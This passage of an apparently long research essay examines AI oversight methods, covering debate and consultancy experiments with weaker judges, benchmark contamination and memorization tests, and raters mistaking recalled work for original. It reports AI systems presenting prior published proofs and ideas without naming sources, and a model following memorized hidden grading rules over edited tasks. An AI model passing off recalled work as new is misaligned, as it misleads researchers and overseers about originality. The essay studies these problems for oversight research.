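Evidence from debate experiments is indirect. Kenton and colleagues found that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's debating lower than its abilities would suggest, and speculated that models favour output from their own family. Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign that judges ranked debaters more highly when the debaters were built on the same model as the judge. Neither study tested whether shared training data causes such favouritism.

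Later experiments differ in how closely the judge and debater are related. In 2025, Sudhir and colleagues used an OpenAI model to judge debaters from Anthropic and DeepSeek. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge and debater always came from the same developer. Using models from different developers probably reduces the overlap in their prior knowledge but cannot eliminate it, since all the developers train on public text.

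Researchers could measure the effect of shared data by comparing the fraction of errors that related and unrelated judges miss in the same outputs. The judges would need to be about equally capable, because a weaker judge misses more errors whatever it trained on.

### Missing information and weaker reasoning

Using stories that judges cannot see keeps prior knowledge low, but critics object that it tests the wrong kind of gap between judges and debaters. The judge in these experiments may be as clever as the debaters and lack only the text. People who oversee very capable AI systems may have all the relevant information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues expect the gap between overseers and such systems to include mathematical and logical ability, creativity and factual knowledge, and they call the hidden-text judge "artificially" limited.

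Several results suggest that debate helps in these experiments mainly by finding the right passage. Parrish and colleagues' workers did best when they saw extracts without arguments. When Khan and colleagues let their debaters submit only quotations, the model judge was more accurate than when it also read arguments, because arguments helped the debater on the wrong side. The honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of human judges' mistakes after a debate. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, every judge did better by reading the article than by watching a debate about it.

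*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with "double consultancy", where the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither side replies to the other. On easier questions, the judge scored 82.5% with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with ordinary consultancy, which presents only one side. On harder questions, the scores were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Most of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy therefore came from the judge reading both sides, although the replies may have helped a little on the harder questions.

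Khan and colleagues tried debates without hidden information before they turned to QuALITY. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate was worse than the best direct method on nine of ten public tests. GPT-4 already scored above 70% on all of these tests, so it needed the debaters less. On a much harder science test, the debaters did not know enough to argue well. GPT-4's debates also did not help Claude 2, a weaker judge, on MMLU.

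Khan and colleagues defend hiding the text partly on practical grounds. It forces the judge to rely on the debaters and lets researchers use the strongest available model as the judge, which mattered because weaker models at the time were too easily misled to give clear results. Missing information is also a problem for overseers, who may not have time to read everything an AI system has read. But Khan and colleagues accept that stronger models may also differ from their supervisors in reasoning, and they suggest returning to weaker judges once better models are available.

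In a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, the judge sees the whole problem and a proposed answer, then decides whether the answer is right. In consultancy, the model that proposed the answer defends it. In debate, a second copy of that model acts as a critic and may agree or disagree. Neither format requires a model to defend an answer it has assessed as false. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

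The results use *macro-F1*, a score that penalises deference by giving equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers. If the proposer is right 62.5% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer has an accuracy of 62.5% but a macro-F1 of about 38%.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
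| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The three large gains were statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, with little change in how often they rejected right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart rather than just more suspicious.

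Elasky and colleagues found that pairings benefited when the critic was better than the judge at telling whether an answer was right and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings that did not benefit, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic was involved. It tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. Removing the replies made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all of the benefit.

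These experiments answer part of the objection, because debate helped some weaker judges who had all the information. They do not show that debate would help with work that has no clear test of correctness. Letting the judge see the problem also brings back the uncertainty about what the models remember, which hiding the stories was meant to reduce. The programming problems come from an existing collection of contest problems, which the models may have seen in training. A critic that remembers the solution to a problem would spot a wrong answer better than the judge, and its critique would help the judge even if the critic could not have found the error by reasoning.

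## Measuring what the evaluated model has memorized

An experimenter can ask a rater whether she has read a story. Asking a model is much less reliable, and developers usually describe their training data too vaguely for outsiders to check whether it includes the story. Researchers therefore have to infer what a model has memorized from its behavior. They need to know this because memorization raises the deference baseline.

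### How a source reaches a model

The simplest way to measure what a model has memorized is to test it on the text itself. Several developers trained models on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks. A model can still memorize passages from a book left out of its training data, because other pages may contain them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, on an essay collection from Books3. The model could continue only a few passages word for word, all of them famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

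A model can also learn what happens in a book from summaries, reviews and study guides. NarrativeQA is a test about whole books and film scripts, but its questions and answers come from Wikipedia summaries, as Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A model trained on Wikipedia has therefore probably been trained on the answers, even if the book itself was not in its training data. Similarly, a model may know a Greek text mainly through its English translation.

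A model's prior knowledge does the most damage when it comes from question sets with answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered the first abstract algebra question in MMLU, then wrote out the next three questions in order, with their options and correct answers, although none of them appeared in its input.

A model that knows a story still has to work out the answer to a question about it, unless it has also seen the answer key. The rater sees the same correct answer in both cases. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a guide to designing tests for language models, therefore advises developers to check for training on the source materials as well as on the questions.

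### Tests for memorization

| Test | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The full training data | Misses paraphrases and translations |
| Completing a passage | The exact text, and ideally the model's token probabilities | Misses a model that knows the plot but not the wording |
| Filling in masked names | Passages that do not give the name away | Misses the same models, and some names are guessable |
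| Answering without the source | Questions with known answers | Mistakes good guesses for memory |
| Statistical tests | Usually token probabilities | Mistakes predictable text for familiar text |
| Old items against new ones | New items of equal difficulty | Mistakes harder items for unfamiliar ones |

Text overlap is the most direct test, but usually only the developer can run it. *HRM-Text* (2026), which presents a small language model, searched the model's training data for runs of 13 and 20 tokens that also appeared in test questions. It called a question clean if less than 20% of it overlapped and dirty if at least 80% did, then compared scores. One version of the model still scored 81.1 on 5,904 reading-test questions with no overlap.

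The measured overlap depends on what counts as a match. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) reports that, in a test of translation from Egyptian hieroglyphs into German, 32% of the German sentences also appeared in the training data. A looser rule, based on shared runs of eight tokens, raised this to 50%. Removing the documents that the test sentences came from helped little, because half of the repeated sentences also appeared in other documents.

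Overlap searches also miss reworded questions. Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* A test question asks about a tool for indicating air pressure, and a training question asks which weather instrument measures air pressure. The answer to both is a barometer. To catch such pairs, they used a model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, but they had to read pairs themselves to choose a cutoff score.

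In the masked-name test, which Kent Chang and colleagues used in 2023, researchers remove a character's name from a passage that contains no other names and ask the model to restore it. A person who has not memorized the passage has almost no chance of getting the name right. A model can fail this test even if it has learned how the story ends.

Testing whether a model can answer without the source comes closer to measuring what an oversight experimenter needs to know. In an early example, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarize novels and wanted to see whether another model could answer NarrativeQA questions from the summaries. When they tried GPT-3 as the answering model, it did extremely well without any summary. The largest version beat the published records on every measure but one, where it came very close. If they had given GPT-3 the summaries and reported only the final score,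 poor summaries would have looked excellent. For their main results, they used a different answering model, which did need the summaries.

Some statistical tests examine the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in a benchmark. Unusually high probabilities across the whole benchmark suggest that the model was trained on it. Other methods check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to a shuffled order. But *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* points out that high probabilities need not mean memorization, and *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) argues that contamination tests are unreliable for models that reason before answering.

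Comparing a model's results on old items with its results on new or altered ones requires no access to its internals. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes such a comparison on 89 programming tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are consistent with memorization, but the altered tasks may also have been harder. Testing both versions on a model that had never seen the originals would measure any difference in difficulty.

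### What a recited question proves

The strictest evidence of memorization comes from models that recite test items that were not in their prompts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models (models not trained as chatbots) a few solved examples and a question, then let them keep writing. It counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and its reference answer. ERNIE leaked 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and reproduced a typo from one of them. It also leaked 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of the other two.

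The researchers then rescored each model with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. On OpenBookQA its score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%.

ERNIE's 14.2% on OpenBookQA is a share of all the questions, and only 14.6% of them had not leaked, so it answered about 97% of the unleaked questions correctly. On GSM8K, it answered 92% of the leaked questions correctly and 86% of the rest. Either ERNIE could have answered most of the leaked questions without having seen them, or it had memorized many more questions than the strict test caught. Recitation proves that a model has seen an item, but it does not show how much the model's score depended on having seen it.

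### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Cooper and colleagues measured memorization of whole books by giving models 50 tokens from a book and calculating the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. For text that a model has not memorized, this probability is tiny. Even if the model gave each correct token a 90% chance, the chance of producing all 50 would be

> 0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

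They counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1%. As a check, they tested models from Meta's Llama family on books published after training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to that threshold.

They ran the test on 200 books and 14 models. Most models had memorized little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Passages it would reproduce at least half the time covered 43% of the *Harry Potter* book, compared with 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel.

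Commercial chatbots memorize books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that two 2025 models reproduced 70% and 77% of the same *Harry Potter* novel, although most trials with other books yielded 10% or less of the text.

An average memorization rate is a poor guide to any particular source. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but it had memorized far more of *1984*, so an experimenter using that novel could not rely on the average. Testing for memorized passages also gives only a lower bound on what the model knows, because oversight experiments usually ask about events and motives, which a model can know without remembering the wording.

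### Adding test material to training on purpose

These tests show what a model has memorized, but not how memorization affects its score. To measure that effect, researchers train two versions of a model, one with the test material and one without.

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, tested how training on test sentences affects machine translation scores. They removed the test sentences that already appeared in their training data, about 10%, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They then resumed training from earlier points with test sentences mixed in. They scored the translations with *BLEU*, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation.

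When the training data included test sentences with their translations, scores rose by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one. Including only the originals or only the translations had small, inconsistent effects. To check whether the models had become better at translation in general, Kocyigit and colleagues also tested them on sentences from the following year. The gains on the contaminated test were up to 26 points larger than the gains on the new one, so most of the improvement was specific to the sentences in the training data.

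The timing of contamination also mattered. In one case, test material added early in training raised scores by about 70 points, but the gain shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. Spreading the material evenly through training, which is closer to what happens when developers shuffle web pages, inflated the final scores most. Contamination had no measurable effect in three languages that were almost absent from the training data, so a model seems to need some grasp of a language before it can use a leaked answer.

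Contamination can also spread to language pairs that the model never trained on. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Bloomz, a model trained on FLORES, a test that contains the same sentences in many languages. Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 BLEU when translating FLORES into languages such as Tamil and Malayalam. On two other collections of text, its translations from English into the same languages scored close to zero. On FLORES, it even scored above 10 on some translations from Ewe and Maori, which it had not trained on.

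Bloomz seems to have memorized the target sentences and to need only a hint about which one to produce. It still scored 62 when Tan and colleagues paraphrased the Vietnamese sentences before it translated them into Tamil. Proper names may be part of the hint. Replacing every name in the source lowered Bloomz's scores by 10 to 20 points, but Llama, which had reportedly not trained on FLORES, also lost about 10. Some loss is unavoidable because the reference translations still contain the old names, so only Bloomz's extra loss suggests memorization.

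Tan and colleagues then trained Llama on FLORES sentences between English and ten other languages until it had memorized them. BLEU rose by up to 16 points for most language pairs the model had not trained on, but COMET, a measure designed to reflect meaning, fell for nearly all pairs. Tan and colleagues suggest that a few sentences reproduced perfectly raised the average BLEU score while the other translations got worse. A reader might have preferred the uncontaminated model's output.

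The effect also appears outside translation. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose with the amount of contamination and the size of the model, while further training on fresh data reduced the gain. In an experiment from *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, adding three copies of six tests to the training data raised a model's average score from 42.5% to 53.3%, which is more than half of the gain from using 80 times as much clean data.

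A system can score well on memorized test items without having the skill being tested. In the hieroglyphic study, a program that looked up sentences in the training data, without translating anything, scored 81.8 BLEU on the contaminated items. The translation models scored as high as 83.8 on those items but only 31 to 39 on clean ones. The exact gap is uncertain because the clean set has only 34 sentences, and they are slightly longer.

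### Experts rating translations of Galen

All of these experiments used automatic scores. In a study of ancient Greek medicine, experts instead rated translations of two works, only one of which could have been in a model's training data in English.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) uses two works by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. *On Mixtures* explains his theory of bodily qualities and has two English translations, published in 2018 and 2020. *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds* is a book of recipes, mostly for plasters, and has no published English translation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translated the same ten passages of about 215 words from each work, producing 60 translations.

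The experts read the translations in random order without knowing which model had written them. At least two experts marked the errors in each translation against the Greek, then met to settle every disagreement. The score depends on how serious the errors are:

> score = 100 − 100 × (minor + 5 × major + 25 × critical) / words

A single critical error in a 215-word passage therefore lowers the score by almost 12 points. Zainaldin and colleagues treated scores below 87 as failures. Under a stricter rule, meant for readers who cannot check the Greek, they also counted any critical error as a failure.

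| | *On Mixtures* (translated before) | *Composition of Drugs* (never translated) |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert score | 95.2 | 79.9 |
| Critical errors | 5 | 57 |
| Share of errors involving terminology | 44% | 75% |
| Translations that pass the stricter rule | 87% | 43% |
| Average BLEU | 33.3 | 17.1 |

Two passages account for most of the difference in expert scores. Both contain many names of minerals and plants, and all three models failed on them. GPT-5 scored zero on one, with 13 critical errors. Without these two passages, the drug book averages 91.4. Without a third difficult passage as well, it averages 93.1, only 2.1 points below *On Mixtures*. But the remaining translations were still less reliable, with eight critical errors in 21, compared with five in 30 for *On Mixtures*.

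By contrast, the automatic BLEU score was 48.6% lower for the drug book, and still 47.4% lower without the three hardest passages. On *On Mixtures*, where all the translations were fairly good, none of the seven automatic measures correlated significantly with the experts' scores. COMET also gave 73.3 to the translation that the experts scored at zero. A researcher using only automatic measures would have misjudged both the size of the gap and where it came from.

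The raters also had prior knowledge. One of the main evaluators had written the reference translations of the drug passages, since no published ones existed. This made her well qualified to find errors, but she may also have been stricter about wording that differed from her own. Requiring agreement with a second expert would have limited this bias. The study measures how good the translations are, but provides little evidence on whether someone who doesn't know Greek could have judged them.

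### Why the evidence for memorization is partial

Zainaldin and colleagues considered whether the models did better on *On Mixtures* because they had memorized its published translations. Their main evidence is a gap in BLEU scores. On the easier passages, experts rated the models' translations of the two works almost equally, but the translations of *On Mixtures* shared far more wording with their references. Models that had seen the published translations would produce this pattern.

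Zainaldin and colleagues call this support partial. When they compared the output with one published translation at a time, BLEU ranged from 13 to 36, whereas they would expect more than 50 from verbatim copying. The comparison between the two texts was also uneven, because *On Mixtures* had two reference translations and the drug book only one, and a translation has more chances to match when there are two. They acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the gap.

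They also argue that difficulty explains much of the difference in expert scores. For each passage, they calculated the share of words that are rare or absent in a large collection of ancient Greek literature. Within the drug book, this share correlated with the expert score at −0.97. Without the two worst passages, the correlation was −0.71, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

This shows why the models failed on parts of the drug book, but not how well they would have done on *On Mixtures* without its translations. No passage in the drug book has a published translation, so comparing those passages cannot measure how much remembering a translation helps. A word that is rare in Greek literature is probably also rare in the models' training data. The explanation based on rarity therefore also involves prior knowledge, but of vocabulary rather than a particular translation.

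Adding a drug manual that has already been translated and an essay that hasn't would help separate the effect of memorized translations from that of vocabulary. The models should do better on the manual if memorization matters most, and better on the essay if vocabulary does.

### From better output to an overrated overseer

The table compares two hypothetical raters who cannot read Greek and must decide which of the 60 translations to trust. One trusts every translation, and the other is the careful rater from the earlier example, who catches 70% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 15% of good ones. The experts' stricter rule provides the correct answers, and the pass rates are real.

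| Rater | *On Mixtures* | *Composition of Drugs* |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts everything | 87% | 43% |
| Checks carefully | 83% | 77% |

An experimenter who used only *On Mixtures* would conclude that trusting every translation works slightly better than checking. Only four of its 30 translations fail, so each failure caught or missed would change the measured catch rate by 25 percentage points. An uncritical rater would look like a good overseer because the models did better on *On Mixtures*, whether from memory or because its vocabulary is easier.

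This part of the argument is arithmetic, and it applies to anyone who tends to defer. Chang and colleagues also provide some direct evidence that people score higher with a better model. Their participants did better in physics with GPT-4o than with Llama, but those models differed in general ability, and the experiment did not isolate memorization.

The remaining errors may also differ in kind, which would change the share that raters catch. In *On Mixtures*, most errors were minor inaccuracies. In the drug book, the models often named the wrong mineral or plant in fluent English, and Zainaldin and colleagues warn that readers without Greek cannot see such mistakes. If so, a catch rate measured on a text familiar to the model would be too high for an unfamiliar one. It could also be too low, because a model that knows a source well may make only subtle mistakes about it.

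Memory can even cause errors. In an earlier audit described in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 stated, in 23% of its attempts, grading rules that were in a test's hidden files but not in the model's instructions. When the auditors edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the model kept following the old rule. Hartill and colleagues mention a similar effect in a small model, whose results improved after they removed training questions that nearly duplicated test questions but had different answers. A rater who also remembers the original version of a task could easily approve an answer that is right for that version but wrong for the edited one.

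Controlled experiments have measured only the first step in this chain, in which contamination raises automatic scores. The Galen study suggests that experts also give familiar texts better ratings, but it could not separate familiarity from difficulty. None of these studies measured whether a model's memorization of the source changes the share of errors that non-experts catch, so this effect remains an inference.

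Researchers could test this with Kocyigit and colleagues' method. They would continue training two copies of the same model, adding a set of stories to only one copy's training data, and have both models answer questions about those stories. Non-experts who did not know which model they were judging would mark the answers right or wrong. Because the stories and questions would be identical, any difference in the share of errors that raters caught would come from what the model had memorized.

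## Recalled work that raters take for original

Memorization can also earn a model credit for originality. Judging whether an idea is new is harder than checking a summary against one book, because the rater has to compare the idea with everything anyone has published, and she has read very little of that. If a model repeats an idea, proof or passage from a paper she has never seen, it will look as new to her as an original one.

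Adding raters helps only if some of them know the earlier work. Otherwise, the panel's answer becomes more precise but is still wrong. If one in ten researchers in a field has read the paper, there is a 73% chance that none of three randomly picked raters has read it, and a 35% chance that none of ten has. If the ten come from a neighbouring field where only one researcher in 100 has read it, the chance is 90%. For three raters from a group in which half have read it, the chance is only 12.5%.

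Averaging can also hide the score of the one rater who recognizes the idea. If she gives it 1 out of 10 for novelty and two others give it 6, the average is 4.3, which looks like a mild difference of opinion. But if she can name the paper it came from, the other two scores don't matter, because the idea isn't new.

### Researchers rate AI ideas as more novel

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas from people and from an AI system. All the ideas concerned prompting, or finding better ways to word instructions to language models. Forty-nine researchers each wrote one proposal. The AI system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searched for related papers, drafted 4,000 short ideas per topic, discarded the 95% that were near-duplicates, and ranked the rest. Si and colleagues then used a model to rewrite every proposal in the same style. In a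 small test, experts could not tell the AI proposals from the human ones.

Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Ideas | Novelty (out of 10) | Overall score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by researchers | 4.84 | 4.68 |
| Written and ranked by AI | 5.64 | 4.85 |
| Written by AI, chosen by a researcher | 5.81 | 5.34 |

Both differences in novelty were statistically significant. However, 37 of the 49 writers had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked their submissions at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. Reviewers also often disagreed with each other. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to sort ideas into the best and worst, the other half agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

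In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas from both groups. The human ideas then scored higher on many measures. The study tested how well the ideas worked in practice, but it did not check whether someone had already published them.

The reviewers in the first study knew some of the earlier work, and 80 of their reviews linked to existing papers to argue that an idea was not new. But they spent only about 32 minutes on each review, and nobody had told them to suspect copying.

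### Experts look for copying

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that AI-written research was plagiarized and to look for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents, of which 36 were new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' system, 4 were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and 10 were papers by another system, The AI Scientist.

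Experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the source papers' authors to check. Experts gave 18 documents (36%) a 4 or 5, and the source authors confirmed 12 of these (24% of all documents). Gupta and Pruthi could not reach some of the other authors.

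One of the confirmed cases came from the earlier study by Si and colleagues. The proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", estimates how sure a model is by generating several solutions and measuring how well they agree. Three reviewers in that study gave it 6 out of 10 for novelty, and one wrote that they had looked for the same idea and could not find it. Gupta and Pruthi's experts matched every step to a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues. The proposal used the term "resonance graph" for what the paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", so a search for the proposal's terms would probably have missed the paper.

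The changed instruction asked raters where an idea came from instead of how novel it seemed. A rater can give a fair novelty score if nothing similar comes to mind, but to identify a source she has to search, and her answer is a paper that other people can read and compare with the idea.

Other things also changed. The experts worked on topics from their own specialities and chose three of five proposals to assess, and most of the documents were new. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that telling people to expect plagiarism may lead them to see too much of it. In four cases, a source paper's authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more. The biggest gap is that the experts examined no human-written proposals. Some of those might also have matched earlier papers, so the 24% figure does not show that AI systems copy more than people do.

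Copying on this scale could still matter for the 2024 result. Suppose 24% of the AI ideas were copies, and reviewers who recognized them would have scored them 2 instead of the average 5.64. The AI average would then fall to about 4.8, level with the human ideas. This is only an illustration, because reviewers had already marked down some ideas they recognized, and human ideas might lose points too.

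A match also doesn't prove that the model remembered the paper. The system put titles and abstracts of related papers into the model's prompt, so the model could have copied from those, or arrived at the same idea independently. In each case, a rater who doesn't know the paper mistakes the idea for a new one.

### Automatic checks for copying

Gupta and Pruthi also asked GPT-4o to disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested whether automatic checks could recognize them.

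| Check | Copies caught |
|---|---|
| Model is given the source paper | 89% |
| Model searches a database of papers | 51% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 69% (GPT-4o) |
| Model relies on what it knows | 1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 33% (GPT-4o) |
| OpenScholar, an academic search system | 0% of 36 |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker | 0% of 36 |

The models could usually recognize a copy once they had the right paper, so the main difficulty was finding it. The system that wrote the proposals already included a search-based check, which removed only about 1% of them. Some checks of this kind also compare an idea with one paper at a time, so an idea assembled from two or three papers could easily pass. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) gives examples in which such a check labeled an idea novel because no single paper was close enough.

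The test contained only copies, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 100%. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also measured false alarms, using 380 disguised papers and 400 AI-written ideas containing something that researchers later published. With a newer model, Si and colleagues' check caught all 380 copies but also rejected 96% of the new ideas. Two other checks, one of them by Liu and colleagues, caught about 97% of the copies and rejected less than 4% of the new ideas. However, Liu and colleagues had placed each source paper in a list of at most 20, which removed most of the difficulty of finding it.

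### Erdős problems that were already solved

Mathematics offers clearer cases, because people can compare two proofs line by line. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems scattered across papers and letters, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, collects them on a website. A problem is listed there as open if, roughly, at least one mathematician has searched for a published solution without finding one.

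In October 2025, the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used GPT-5 to search for solutions that the site had missed. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies from OpenAI, they describe finding published solutions to ten problems. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and the post has since been deleted. The confusion arose because Weil's announcement left out the references that GPT-5 had supplied.

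In another case from the same collection, the model did not name its source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong attempts, it produced an elegant proof of half of the answer. They found the other half themselves and thought they had a new result. Then they learned that Noga Alon had published the full answer nearly three years earlier, including the same proof GPT-5 had given them. Even specialists in the right field had missed the paper. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro what it knew about the question, it named Alon's paper.

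### How mathematicians checked later claims

On Christmas Day 2025, the student Kevin Barreto posted an AI solution to Erdős problem 333 that he believed was the first of its kind. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in 1977 (*Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Quanta Magazine, 2026).

Barreto's next claim, on problem 728, went through more checks. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes them:

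1. An AI system wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.
2. Users of the site agreed on what Erdős had meant by a vaguely worded question, and the AI system extended its proof to cover it.
3. A user with a record of finding earlier solutions searched for one and found nothing.
4. Other users asked Carl Pomerance, who had published closely related work. He replied that a similar result should follow from changes to his own argument, and then wrote it up.

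The Lean proof shows that the result is correct, but only the literature search gives evidence about whether it is new. Sothanaphan accepts that an earlier solution could still exist. Pomerance's reply shows that a result can be new and still be close to what a specialist already knew how to do.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Of the 200 answers that mathematicians could clearly mark right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős intended. Nine of those 13 solutions were already in the literature. The system pointed to a published solution in five cases, and in the other four it produced a solution that people later found in earlier work. One of these problems was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection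 test.

At one point, Feng and colleagues believed that nine of their solutions were new. After they searched further for earlier work, the number fell to four, though no one had found a mathematical error. They describe this search as the longest and hardest part of the project. The system's written reasoning showed no sign of copying from a paper, but the system could have learned a solution in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

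Old solutions can be very hard to find. Feng and colleagues traced one to a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. Sawhney and Sellke found another in a paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem and uses different terms.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts results from a public list of AI work on Erdős problems, up to June 2026. AI systems had produced results on 81 problems with little human help. For 24 of those, about 30%, someone later found comparable earlier work. The share could still rise if someone finds such work for any of the other 57.

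AI systems have also solved problems that really were open. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős posed it in 1946 and offered $500 for an answer, according to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). Mathematicians had studied it for decades and generally believed it was true, so they are unlikely to have overlooked a published counterexample. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released results on ten more open problems in August, all with Lean proofs. Since AI systems can produce new mathematics, judging whether a particular result is original means checking whether someone had already published it. This is easier for a famous problem than for an obscure one.

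### What a novelty rating needs

A failed search is only as informative as the search was thorough. Suppose 30% of apparently new results have a precedent. If a quick search finds half of the precedents that exist, a result that passes still has an 18% chance of having one:

> (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18%

If a search finds 90% of them, the chance falls to 4%. A novelty rating should therefore state where the rater searched and for how long. Bloom, Terence Tao and others now post failed AI searches on the Erdős site, which gives later readers some evidence that a problem is still open.

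Thirty-two minutes is probably too short for a careful search, especially if the rater also has to judge whether the idea would work. Some raters could assess quality while others look only for earlier work and have to name a paper if they reject an idea. Whoever wrote that paper could then check the match, which is how Gupta and Pruthi had theirs checked.

Raters should also come from the exact subfield. A person can know a broad topic like "factuality in language models" well without having read much on one way of measuring uncertainty. Even specialists miss earlier work, as Guruswami and Gopalan did, so it makes sense to give them a search tool and to ask a model separately for earlier work. But models are a poor replacement for the specialists. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested models on 1,381 research ideas and found that their explanations resembled experts' explanations but their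 verdicts often differed.

### The value of finding forgotten work

Finding an old solution can be as useful as producing a new one. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on an Erdős problem before discovering that someone had already solved it. GPT-5 found the solution to another problem from a screenshot, although the paper that posed the problem is 100 pages long and has about 700 citations. For a third problem, GPT-5 translated and explained the main work, which was in German. In the same collection, the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that language models often help him find out whether one of his ideas is already in the literature.

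These benefits, such as letting a mathematician stop working on a solved problem, depend on the model naming the source. A researcher who receives an unlabelled copy may start work on a problem that has already been solved. The researchers who carried out ideas for Si and colleagues' follow-up study each spent more than 100 hours on the task.

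## Sources published after training or never published

Experimenters can pick a source that the model could not have learned from. This avoids having to search for earlier work after the model has answered, which is slow and proves little if the search finds nothing. Such a *fresh source* is either unpublished or appeared after the model's *training cutoff*, the date after which no text entered its training data. For example, a model whose training data ends in January cannot have memorized a novel that came out the following May.

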